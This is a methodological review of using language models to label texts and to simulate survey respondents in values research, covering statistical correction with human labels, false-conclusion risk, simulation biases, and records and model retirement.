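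The team could test the correction because trained people had already labelled all the bills. They drew 5,000 bills at random, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and calculated the coefficients with and without the correction. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer. If the intervals worked as intended, every figure would be 95%.

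| Model | Uncorrected, typical case | Uncorrected, bad case | Corrected, typical case | Corrected, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The typical case is the median, and in the bad case only 5% of combinations did worse. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini usually came close to 95% without correction, so a researcher could often use their labels as they are. Correction is still safer, because nobody can tell from the model's labels alone which regressions are the bad cases. The corrected intervals were reliable for every model, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and results were similar with only 125 human labels.

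### What the correction methods assume

The calculation for the two groups is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Their version averages the model's labels over all 5,000 posts instead of the remaining 4,500, which lowers the standard error slightly, to .021. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, reaches the same result by a route that is easier to use in regressions. It gives every post a new score:

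score = model label + (human label − model label) ÷ chance that people label the post

For a post that nobody labelled, the score is the model's label. In the example, people label one post in ten, so a wrongly flagged post in the human sample scores 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ .1, or −9, and a missed post scores 10. These scores make sense only when added up, because each error in the sample stands for about ten in the corpus. The model flagged 1,200 posts in group B. The 40 wrongly flagged posts in the sample subtract 400 from that count and the 20 missed posts add 200, which gives the correct total of 1,000. The researcher can then use the scores as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

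Neither method assumes anything about the model, so both work however biased it is. *Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) compares what such methods do require. Both need human labels that the researcher accepts as correct, and a known probability of each post being chosen for human labeling. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs this probability to be the same for every post. Design-based supervised learning lets it vary, which is useful for rare values. For example, people could label a random 20% of the posts that a model flags and 5% of the rest, and the formula would give each error the right weight.

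However, every post must have some chance of being selected for human labeling. Researchers who study a rare value often have people label only the posts that contain certain keywords, which Dell and Rambachan warn against. If people check only posts with words like "custom" or "heritage", researchers can't tell from the sample how often the model misses tradition in posts without those words, where it probably makes the most mistakes.

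How much the model's labels add depends on how closely they follow the human ones. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for the number of human labels that the combined data are worth. If people label *n* of *N* posts, and the correlation between human and model labels is *ρ*, then

effective number of labels = *n* × *N* ÷ (*n* + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *ρ*²))

The correlation is .75 in group A and .66 in group B, so 500 human labels are equivalent to about 1,010 in group A and 820 in group B. These figures are higher than those for the simple correction because they assume a method that gives the model's labels the best possible weight instead of full weight. A bigger corpus would raise them, but even with unlimited posts, 500 labels from group A would be equivalent to at most 500 ÷ (1 − .75²), or about 1,140.

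For a rare value, the simple correction can make estimates less precise. Suppose only 2% of posts express a value, and the model finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Most of its positive labels are then wrong. With 500 human labels, the standard error for one group's share is .006 from the human labels alone and .011 after adding the model's labels. Giving the model's labels the best weight would avoid this loss of precision, but the estimate would still be only about as precise as one from 600 human labels alone. Researchers studying values such as humility or power should therefore check how well the model's labels correlate with human labels in a small pilot before they expect the model to save them much human work.

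### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion if they used a model's labels without correcting them. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean a false statistical conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, which can happen even when the researcher is honest.

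The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including the stance of tweets, the ideology of British party manifestos and the politeness of online messages. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The team wrote 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one of the two tests was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, or if both were but pointed in opposite directions.

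| Source of labels | False difference, where people found none | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is half the sum of the other three columns. The best models were wrong about 31% of the time by this measure, and the smallest were hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference and its direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

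A false positive rate of 26% is bad, since a test at the 5% level should produce about 5%. Some of the errors are minor, though. If the human labels give a *p*-value of .06 and the model's labels give .04, the researchers count the model as wrong, even though the results are nearly identical. A second team of human coders would also have disagreed with the first about some borderline hypotheses, and without that comparison it's hard to say how much worse the models are. The researchers report, however, that the risk of error stayed about the same when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

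In another way the test was easy, because the team removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. A study of values can't do that without losing many of its posts. On the other hand, the models were limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply, so they couldn't reason in writing before answering.

### What raises the risk

The risk was highest for results close to the 5% threshold, where error rates approached 70%. It also depended heavily on the task, ranging from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and the framing of issues. These last two tasks are probably closer to measuring values. More accurate labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of .93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

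Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk, so a high kappa is not a good reason to hand a task over to a model. Whether the prompt was detailed or included solved examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the team could explain. But they could explain only 15% of the total variation, so even a researcher who knows all these risk factors can't predict well which conclusions will be wrong.

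Baumann and colleagues also considered dishonest researchers, who could try many combinations and report only the one that suits them. For more than nine in ten hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. Such researchers could hide real differences just as easily, and could reverse about two thirds of them. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference for about 70% of hypotheses.

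Some of this comes from the number of attempts. Each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, even with perfect labels. Repeated attempts are now much easier to make, because running 90 prompts takes an afternoon, whereas hiring 90 teams of coders would be very expensive and many people would know about the attempts.

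### The price of correction

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Correction worked much better. With 100 human labels, a method called confidence-driven inference brought the false positive rate down to about 5%. It has people label mainly the texts the model is likely to get wrong, and estimates how much weight to give the model's other labels.

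However, correction raised the rate of missed or reversed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the example of the two groups, the corrected standard error is much larger, so a real gap of four points often fails to reach significance. Analyses of uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because they yield significant results so readily. A researcher who gets a non-significant corrected result should therefore report the whole interval and not conclude that the groups are the same.

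On average, the lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model. Ludwig and colleagues found instead that adding the model's labels always made estimates more precise than the human labels alone, but the two studies tested different things. Ludwig and colleagues used one fairly easy task and measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues used 37 tasks, many of them hard, and counted wrong verdicts. The datasets in Baumann and colleagues' study were also small. None contributed more than about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which leaves little information for a model to add.

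A model that follows the human labels closely is more useful in a corpus of a million posts. But the result is a warning for smaller projects. A team with 2,000 interviews and enough money to label half of them may do best to compare the human labels without using a model.

### Results with newer models

The newest models in the Baumann study, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, are now old. Yang and Wang repeated two published studies with eight models that anyone can download, some of them slightly newer. In one of the studies, an experiment with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools, special lessons improved argumentative writing. The effect was .44 when trained people scored the essays. When the models scored them, it was always positive and significant, but ranged from .19 for Olmo-3-7B to .35 for Gemma-3-27B. The scores from gpt-oss-120B matched the human ones best, but its estimate of the effect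 was not the closest to the original.

In the other study, labels from crowd workers indicated that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than bad. Labels from gpt-oss-120B led to the same conclusion, while those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B led to the opposite one. The difference between the two tasks matters for research on values. The models preserved the direction of the result when they scored essays against a detailed rubric, but some reversed it when they decided whom a news item credits or blames, which often requires inferring what the text leaves unstated. Some of the disagreement on the news items may be due to the crowd workers' mistakes.

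Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, the latest being Claude Opus 4.8. They chose two tasks in which any effect they found had to be false. In the first, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 reviews of scientific papers, all from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% in batches of ten. The six most recent models did better, reaching 3% in only two of 60 tests.

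In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. There was no diet or other treatment between the two days, so the later day should have been lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as a false effect if the model chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. That threshold is well below the 59% needed for statistical significance with 100 pairs. Only two results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which did not give a usable answer for every pair.

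These results suggest that recent models produce fewer false effects on simple questions of fact. They are weaker evidence about how well models label values, because the right answer is harder to define and models tend to share the same biases.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers fix their prompt and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody can try out prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet, and the median wait for a new one was only ten days. In their tests, 73% to 74% of false effects did not carry over to the next model. For the food diaries, luck could explain most of this. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time, so a first result due to luck would fail to repeat 69% of the time anyway.

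The proposal would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it can't remove a bias that the models share. If both models wrongly label mentions of grandparents as tradition, the false gap between groups A and B will remain. Correction with human labels does remove it, and a study can use both safeguards. Ludwig and colleagues add that correction weakens the incentive to search for a convenient prompt, because every corrected result is an estimate of the same true figure. Thomas and colleagues are right that correction doesn't fully prevent manipulation, since a researcher could still run twenty corrected analyses and report the most favourable one.

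### Whether the wording of the prompt matters

Asirvatham and colleagues found that rewriting GABRIEL's prompt in 100 different styles hardly changed its ratings of presidential speeches. This result and the finding that a choice of model and prompt can produce almost any conclusion can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

If a model flags 1,000 of 5,000 posts in group A and 1,085 of 5,000 in group B, the gap of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant (*p* = .036). If the researcher then rewords the prompt and the model drops the label from 15 posts in group B, the *p*-value rises to .084 and the difference is no longer significant. The model gave 9,985 of the 10,000 posts the same label under both prompts, so any measure of agreement between them would be close to perfect. With a gap of ten points, the same 15 posts would not change the conclusion.

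The correlations that Asirvatham and colleagues report can also fail to reveal a shift in one group's scores. If a new wording added five points to every Democrat's score and nothing to anyone else's, the old and new scores could still correlate strongly, even though the gap between the parties would have changed by five points.

Much of the instability in other studies comes from changing the model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separated the effect of the model from that of the prompt wording. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using several wordings of the same instructions. The choice of model accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and differences in how the models treated particular replies accounted for another 17%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%,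 but differences in how the models reacted to the wording accounted for 12%.

The task and format were the same in all these wordings. In another of Messing's tests, which used multiple-choice questions, one prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies broke off before giving an answer, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to prompts from about 3% to 70%. Adding or removing a definition can also change what the model measures, as it did with the tweets about wildlife. Researchers can therefore worry less about style, at least with recent models, and more about definitions, answer formats and the choice of model. If a result is close to the threshold, they still need to check whether a change of style alters it.

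### Confidence intervals that ignore the configuration

A standard confidence interval measures how much the result would change with a different sample of posts, but not with a different model or prompt. Messing's main point is that this omission becomes more serious as the corpus grows, because adding posts reduces only the sampling uncertainty.

Suppose that switching between reasonable configurations typically moves the gap between two groups by 1.5 percentage points. With 5,000 posts per group, the ordinary standard error is about .8 points, and the total uncertainty is √(.8² + 1.5²), or 1.7. With 50,000 posts per group, the ordinary standard error falls to about .26, which makes the reported interval less than a third as wide, but the total uncertainty falls only to 1.5. A 95% interval based only on the ordinary standard error would contain the average result across configurations about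 66% of the time in the smaller study and 26% of the time in the larger one.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Three models judged the answers, each using five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one model and one prompt contained the average across all fifteen combinations only 78% of the time. In an example of political texts and in the safety test, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

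The remedy is to run several models and prompts, average the results and include the variation between them in the interval. Running every combination is rarely necessary. In the safety test, using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which choices matter before paying to label the whole corpus.

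An interval of this kind still doesn't account for bias that the models share, and Dell and Rambachan warn that such biases are common. Correcting the estimate with human labels addresses both shared bias and variation between configurations. The interval then needs no separate allowance for the configuration, because a different model would change the precision of the corrected estimate but not the quantity being estimated.

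## Using models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 62-year-old woman in rural Poland, and ask how important it is to her to follow traditions. The model has none of her own words to read, so it generates an answer that someone like her might give. This makes its output harder to check. When a model labels an existing post as tradition, readers can compare the label with the post, but they can check a generated answer only by asking the woman herself.

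A model that answers survey questions in place of a person is a simulated respondent, and researchers often call a group of them a silicon sample. The method is appealing because surveys are expensive, fewer people agree to take them, and a model can answer thousands of questions overnight.

### Building a simulated respondent

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) followed the usual method. Wang took 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and turned each person's answers to 20 background questions into a paragraph of plain statements, such as "I am female". The prompt added a survey question and its scale, and told the model to answer as this person with a single number. Because each simulated respondent was based on a real one, Wang could compare their answers person by person.

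A profile like this lists only the groups a person belongs to. Two Polish widows of the same age, schooling and income can have the same profile and opposite opinions of the church, so no model could answer correctly for both.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, instead prompted the model with transcripts of interviews with the people it was simulating. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society for about two hours each. The team estimates that the transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten of the later survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. The model had to guess the answers to the other half.

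### The early dispute

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues made the first influential case for silicon samples. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories based on people in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the person's vote with each candidate's name. On average, the model gave a 39% chance of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40% support among the real respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43% and 48% in 2016, and 47% and 41% in 2020. The model's answers to different questions were also linked to each other about as strongly as the real respondents' answers were.

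Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, and that the right backstory can select those of a particular group. They did not claim to predict individuals, and several of the uses they proposed, such as trying out question wordings, come before a human study.

A year later, Bisbee and colleagues published a more demanding test of ChatGPT. They created 30 simulated versions of each of 7,530 respondents from the same survey and asked how warmly each felt towards groups such as Muslims, Republicans and immigrants, from 0 to 100. The averages were again fairly close to those in the human data, but the answers varied too little. The relationships political scientists usually study were often wrong, too. When the team used traits such as age, race and income to explain the answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and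 about a third of these had the opposite sign. Results also changed when the team reworded the profile, and the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model.

Both teams found that the models' average answers were close to those of human respondents, in a country whose politics is widely discussed online. They disagreed about what researchers can conclude from this, and the models they tested are now too old to settle the disagreement.

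### Adding interviews and long questionnaires

In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about politics, religion, family and other subjects. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the information in the prompt. The table shows how often each method's answer matched the person's.

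| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the profile's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. But in games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, no prompted version predicted behaviour clearly better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

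Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gained much less from personal information. They gave each simulated respondent, or "digital twin", a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The twins' answers typically differed from the person's by a quarter of the scale, and twins given only demographics came equally close. The correlation between people and their twins averaged .20, compared with .15 for demographics alone, so the extra answers helped slightly in predicting who would score higher than whom. The twins' average on a question missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking eight to ten people chosen at random.

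The two studies' results differ partly because of the questions they asked. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from interviews and surveys on similar subjects, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies put people in situations that the 500 questions had not covered. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, though Peng and colleagues found no real improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. A researcher who wants to know what people think about something new is closer to Peng and colleagues' situation. Both approaches still require recruiting people, and Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

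### Values across countries

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested simulated respondents on the World Values Survey. They gave four models demographic profiles from 63 countries and 16 questions on subjects such as religion, immigration and economic values. For comparison, they used half of the real respondents to build a lookup table of the most common answer among people of the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. The table matched a person's exact answer 39% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

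This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a lookup table needs real answers to the question, and researchers are most tempted to simulate respondents when they have no real answers. The models were much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, provided that the prompt asked for the probability of each answer rather than a single choice.

Wang's study suggests that the model's success at the country level comes from knowing the country's name. When the profile gave only age, birth year and sex, the model's ranking of the 30 countries on a typical question was unrelated to the real one (a correlation of −.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to .52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement. The model in effect applied one assumption about each country to everyone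 in it, and within countries its simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people (.03, against .21 for an ordinary regression on five demographic facts).

Averaging the scores of each country's neighbours ranked the countries about as accurately as the model did. It also came much closer to their actual scores, with a typical error of 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model.

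The model also ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −.82. Ten of the 11 questions had reversed scales, on which a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words, most of the problem disappeared. Wang could not have detected the mistake from the first set of answers without human data to compare them with. The two models Wang tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may misread a scale less often.

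*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports small improvements over a statistical model. Its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. On questions held out of its training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for the national figure. However, the held-out questions came from families of surveys that the system had already seen. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models and found that the best of them had a worse combined score than a copula, a standard technique that generates artificial respondents from the distributions and correlations in real data.

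### Too little variety within groups

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) says that a silicon sample assumes each simulated answer works like a random draw from the people who fit the profile. If so, 200 simulated Polish widows should disagree with one another as much as 200 real ones, but simulated respondents generally disagree less. The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the real figure when the simulations were based on demographics, and 87% when they were based on interviews and surveys.

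Critics complain that simulated respondents are all alike and also that they are stereotypes. The first fault can produce the second. Suppose two equally large groups average 4.8 and 5.2 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group. Group membership then explains about 1% of the variation in answers. If a simulation gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation within groups to 0.4 points, group membership explains 20%.

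Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and in at least half of the cases the wrong group came out as the most extreme. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) proposes checking comparisons between countries by subtracting the simulated differences from the real ones. A positive result means the model has understated the differences, and a negative one means it has exaggerated them.

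An average can hide how much views vary within a group. Suppose a fifth of a town's young people rate tradition 6 out of 7 and the rest rate it 2, so their average is 2.8. A simulation in which every young person answers 3 gets the average almost right but contains no young traditionalists, so researchers couldn't use it to find out who they are or whether their number is growing. A study of values should also be able to distinguish a town where everyone is lukewarm about tradition from one where a minority is devoted to it and the rest are indifferent.

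More training on human data sometimes helps. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews and answers, it distorted the results less than the prompted Claude model did, though training on demographics alone helped much less. But *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, reports that training on surveys can erase cultural differences. It warns against substituting simulations for real communities, especially marginalized ones. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) develops a way to make a simulated person's answers fit together, but warns that such answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

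### Kinder answers than people give

Simulated respondents also tend to choose the more benevolent answer. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with real respondents on 406 questions from three large surveys and a study of risky choices. They ordered the answers to each question from least to most benevolent and measured how far the models' answers shifted towards the benevolent end.

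The average shift was small, and was largest on questions about avoiding harm and presenting oneself well. On a question with four answers, it was equivalent to about a quarter of the respondents moving one step towards the kinder end. The paper gives totals for 18 models, but its results list 23. All 23 shifted in this direction on self-presentation, and all but one did on harm.

Li and colleagues trace the bias to post-training, the stage that includes alignment training. Versions of Qwen2.5 with this training gave more benevolent answers than versions without it at four of the five sizes tested. This effect is clearer than what researchers have found on labels, perhaps because answering a survey question means directly giving an opinion.

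The team also rewrote the profiles to describe selfish people who tolerate harm. Even then, none of the three models tested gave answers less benevolent than the human average on helping others, avoiding harm or self-presentation. This is a bigger problem for research on values than a shifted average, because a researcher could subtract the shift. For example, a simulated sample with hardly any selfish people could not reproduce the contrast in cooperation that Schwartz found when participants divided money.

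Some of the measured shift may instead come from differences in wording. A language model had rewritten the survey questions so that each could stand alone, while the human respondents had answered the originals. But wording can't explain the difference between the versions of Qwen2.5, which received the same questions.

To correct the bias, Li and colleagues have the model answer each question twice, once with the profile and once as an unspecified survey respondent:

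corrected probability ∝ probability with the profile ÷ (probability without it)^*α*

If the model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 80% with the profile and 70% without it, setting *α* to .5 gives a corrected probability of 72%. In the tests, this setting brought the averages close to the human ones, while a setting of 1 sometimes overshot. Choosing *α* therefore requires human answers for comparison, and the best setting for one set of questions may not suit another.

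People give answers that make them look good too, and survey researchers have ways to reduce this. In a factorial survey experiment, respondents judge descriptions of people or situations whose details vary at random. Someone playing a landlord, for example, is less likely to realize that the study is about prejudice if the applicant's gender is listed alongside a hobby, a job and children. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments, each with about 500 people in Germany or the United States, and gave the same descriptions to eleven open models.

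In the housing experiment, people were less willing to invite a trans woman to a viewing than a man who was not trans, by .21 points on a five-point scale. Llama 3.1 70B's answers showed almost the same prejudice (.18 points) before it was tuned to follow instructions. The tuned version's answers favoured the trans woman by .05 points. A researcher who ran the survey only on the tuned model would have concluded that trans women have a small advantage in finding a flat.

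The models still showed prejudice in other tasks. When asked questions that a text did not answer, they tended to choose the stereotypical answer, and they wrote more toxic text about Black Americans than about white Americans. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that an explicit word such as "trans" triggers polite behaviour that models learn in post-training, so a method that avoids social desirability bias in people fails to do so in models. They did not test this by training models, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned version of Mistral 7B also favoured trans applicants.

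### Why past matches do not justify replacing people

Researchers often defend simulation by repeating a published study with a model and finding a similar result. They then use the model in place of people in a new study. *Validating language models as study participants*, a post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this heuristic validation and argues that reproducing the published result does not justify using the model this way.

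One reason is leakage, since the model's training data may include descriptions of the published study. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to produce the same effect.

Accuracy on one question is weak evidence of accuracy on another. With the same prompt, Wang's model ranked countries well on trust in the police (a correlation of about .80) but in almost exactly reverse order on the rights of gay men and lesbians. Simulated answers, like labels, can also contain differential error.

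Combining simulated answers with some human ones is easier to justify than using simulated answers alone, because researchers can use the human answers to correct the simulated ones, just as they use human labels to correct a model's labels. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated subjects can amplify a small human sample but cannot fully replace it.

The gain is usually modest. Jessica reports that existing demonstrations increased the effective number of respondents by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. The formula for the effective number of labels shows why: with the digital twins' average correlation of .20, 500 human answers would be equivalent to at most 521, a gain that hardly justifies the effort. Jessica also notes that survey answers are often noisier than labels, because coders have usually worked to reduce their disagreements.

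### Trying out a questionnaire

Simulated respondents are easier to justify at the start of a study, when mistakes do less harm. *Position* (2025) argues that simulations can complement human data, for example by piloting policy changes or exploring what might have happened in the past. A team could also give a draft question about tradition to 200 simulated respondents and ask for an explanation of each answer. If some explanations are about religion and others are about family recipes, the team can reword the question before paying anyone to answer it. The team would still need test interviews like those that revealed the Ukrainian refugees' confusion, because the wording may be unclear even if the simulated answers reveal no problem.

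Jessica also suggests using models to generate artificial data under different assumptions, such as that an effect exists only in one small group, to check whether the planned analysis would detect it. The models' biases do little harm here because the data aren't treated as evidence about real people.

Simulations are a bad guide to how many people to recruit. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a team that relied on the better simulations would typically recruit about 1/24 of the people it needed. In one of the experiments, people showed no significant effect, but the simulations based on demographics did. A simulated effect can be a reason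 to run a study with people, but it doesn't establish that people show the effect.

A team also should not drop a question just because simulated respondents all answer it the same way. A simulated pilot would miss the young traditionalists in the town, so a question written to find them would look pointless.

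## Records, privacy and disclosure

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after releasing them. Asirvatham and colleagues tested both models on more than a thousand labelling tasks. After the shutdown, other researchers won't be able to give the models the same texts and compare the answers. They can still check much of a study like this if the team kept the right records, but those records may contain posts by real people, and publishing the records could harm those people.

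### What another researcher needs

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) calls a study replicable if the same data, code and model give the same results, and robust if other reasonable models and prompts lead to similar findings. A second team can also audit a study, checking its labels and calculations for mistakes, without access to the model.

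Replicating a study requires the exact version of the model, so the record should give a name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which refers to one fixed version, rather than just "GPT-5". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that model names containing "latest" switch to newer versions without notice. The record should also include the dates of labelling, the full prompt with its definitions and examples, the settings, and the number of runs.

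An audit requires the raw outputs, which are the model's replies before a script turned them into labels. If the script counted every badly formatted reply as "no value", an auditor who has the replies can find and undo that mistake, even years after the model is withdrawn. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* includes a short program that saves each request with its prompt, model, settings and answer. It also recommends saving the attempts from prompt development, which readers need to judge the risk of LLM hacking.

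The human labels may be the most valuable part of the record. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had models judge whether tweets by American legislators were uncivil. All ten combinations of model and prompt showed Republicans being uncivil more often than Democrats, eight of them significantly, while the human labels showed the opposite. Repeating the analysis with another model would therefore have made a false result look robust. Correcting the estimates with a random sample of the human labels brought even the least accurate within about .02 of the estimate from all the human labels.

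Other researchers can apply this correction later if the archive contains the human labels and the sampling plan, which gives each text's chance of being selected for human labelling.

### Models that change or disappear

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three for specialized variants. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day as the original. These presumably include the model that Epstein and colleagues built to predict how readers rate posts on X.

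Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models available again but has not promised to.

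Labels can also vary while a model is still available. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. Labels from company-hosted models varied more than those from crowd workers, enough to affect statistical results. Labels from an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computers varied less than the crowd workers'. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that labels from different pools might have varied more.

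Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a team can archive the exact version it used. The archived copy needs a permanent identifier because the sites that host the models can change or remove files. Renting suitable hardware for the models Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested often costs $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. Even with the same model, differences in software can change some labels, and researchers sometimes run compressed versions that behave differently from the original.

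Archiving an open-weight model doesn't correct its biases or let researchers see what it was trained on. Most developers keep at least part of their training data private, which makes leakage hard to rule out. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera name only one notable exception, the OLMo models from the research institute AI2.

Even a fixed model can vary between runs, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if it falls within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. In three runs on political adverts, the open model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of .5128, .5124 and .5144, which gives a range of about .511 to .515. A replication that scored .505 would fail, even though so small a difference might not affect any conclusion. A less stable model would have a wider range, so its replications would pass more easily. A better margin would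 be the largest change in the study's main estimate that would leave its conclusion intact. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend comparing the estimates.

### Registering the configuration

Registering a study means depositing a dated plan in a public archive before producing the results. A team using a language model can test a few configurations on a small pilot sample, choose one and register it before labelling the rest of the corpus. The table shows an example entry for an invented study.

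| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do posts in rural forums express tradition more often than posts in urban forums? |
| Corpus | 60,000 public posts from each type of forum, all from 2025 |
| Definition | Schwartz's tradition; codebook attached, with rules for irony and criticism of customs |
| Model | Gemma 4 31B, uncompressed; file identifier attached; run on university computers |
| Prompt and settings | Full text attached; one post per request; temperature 0; one run |
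| Unusable replies | Ask once more, then record "absent"; report the number in each group |
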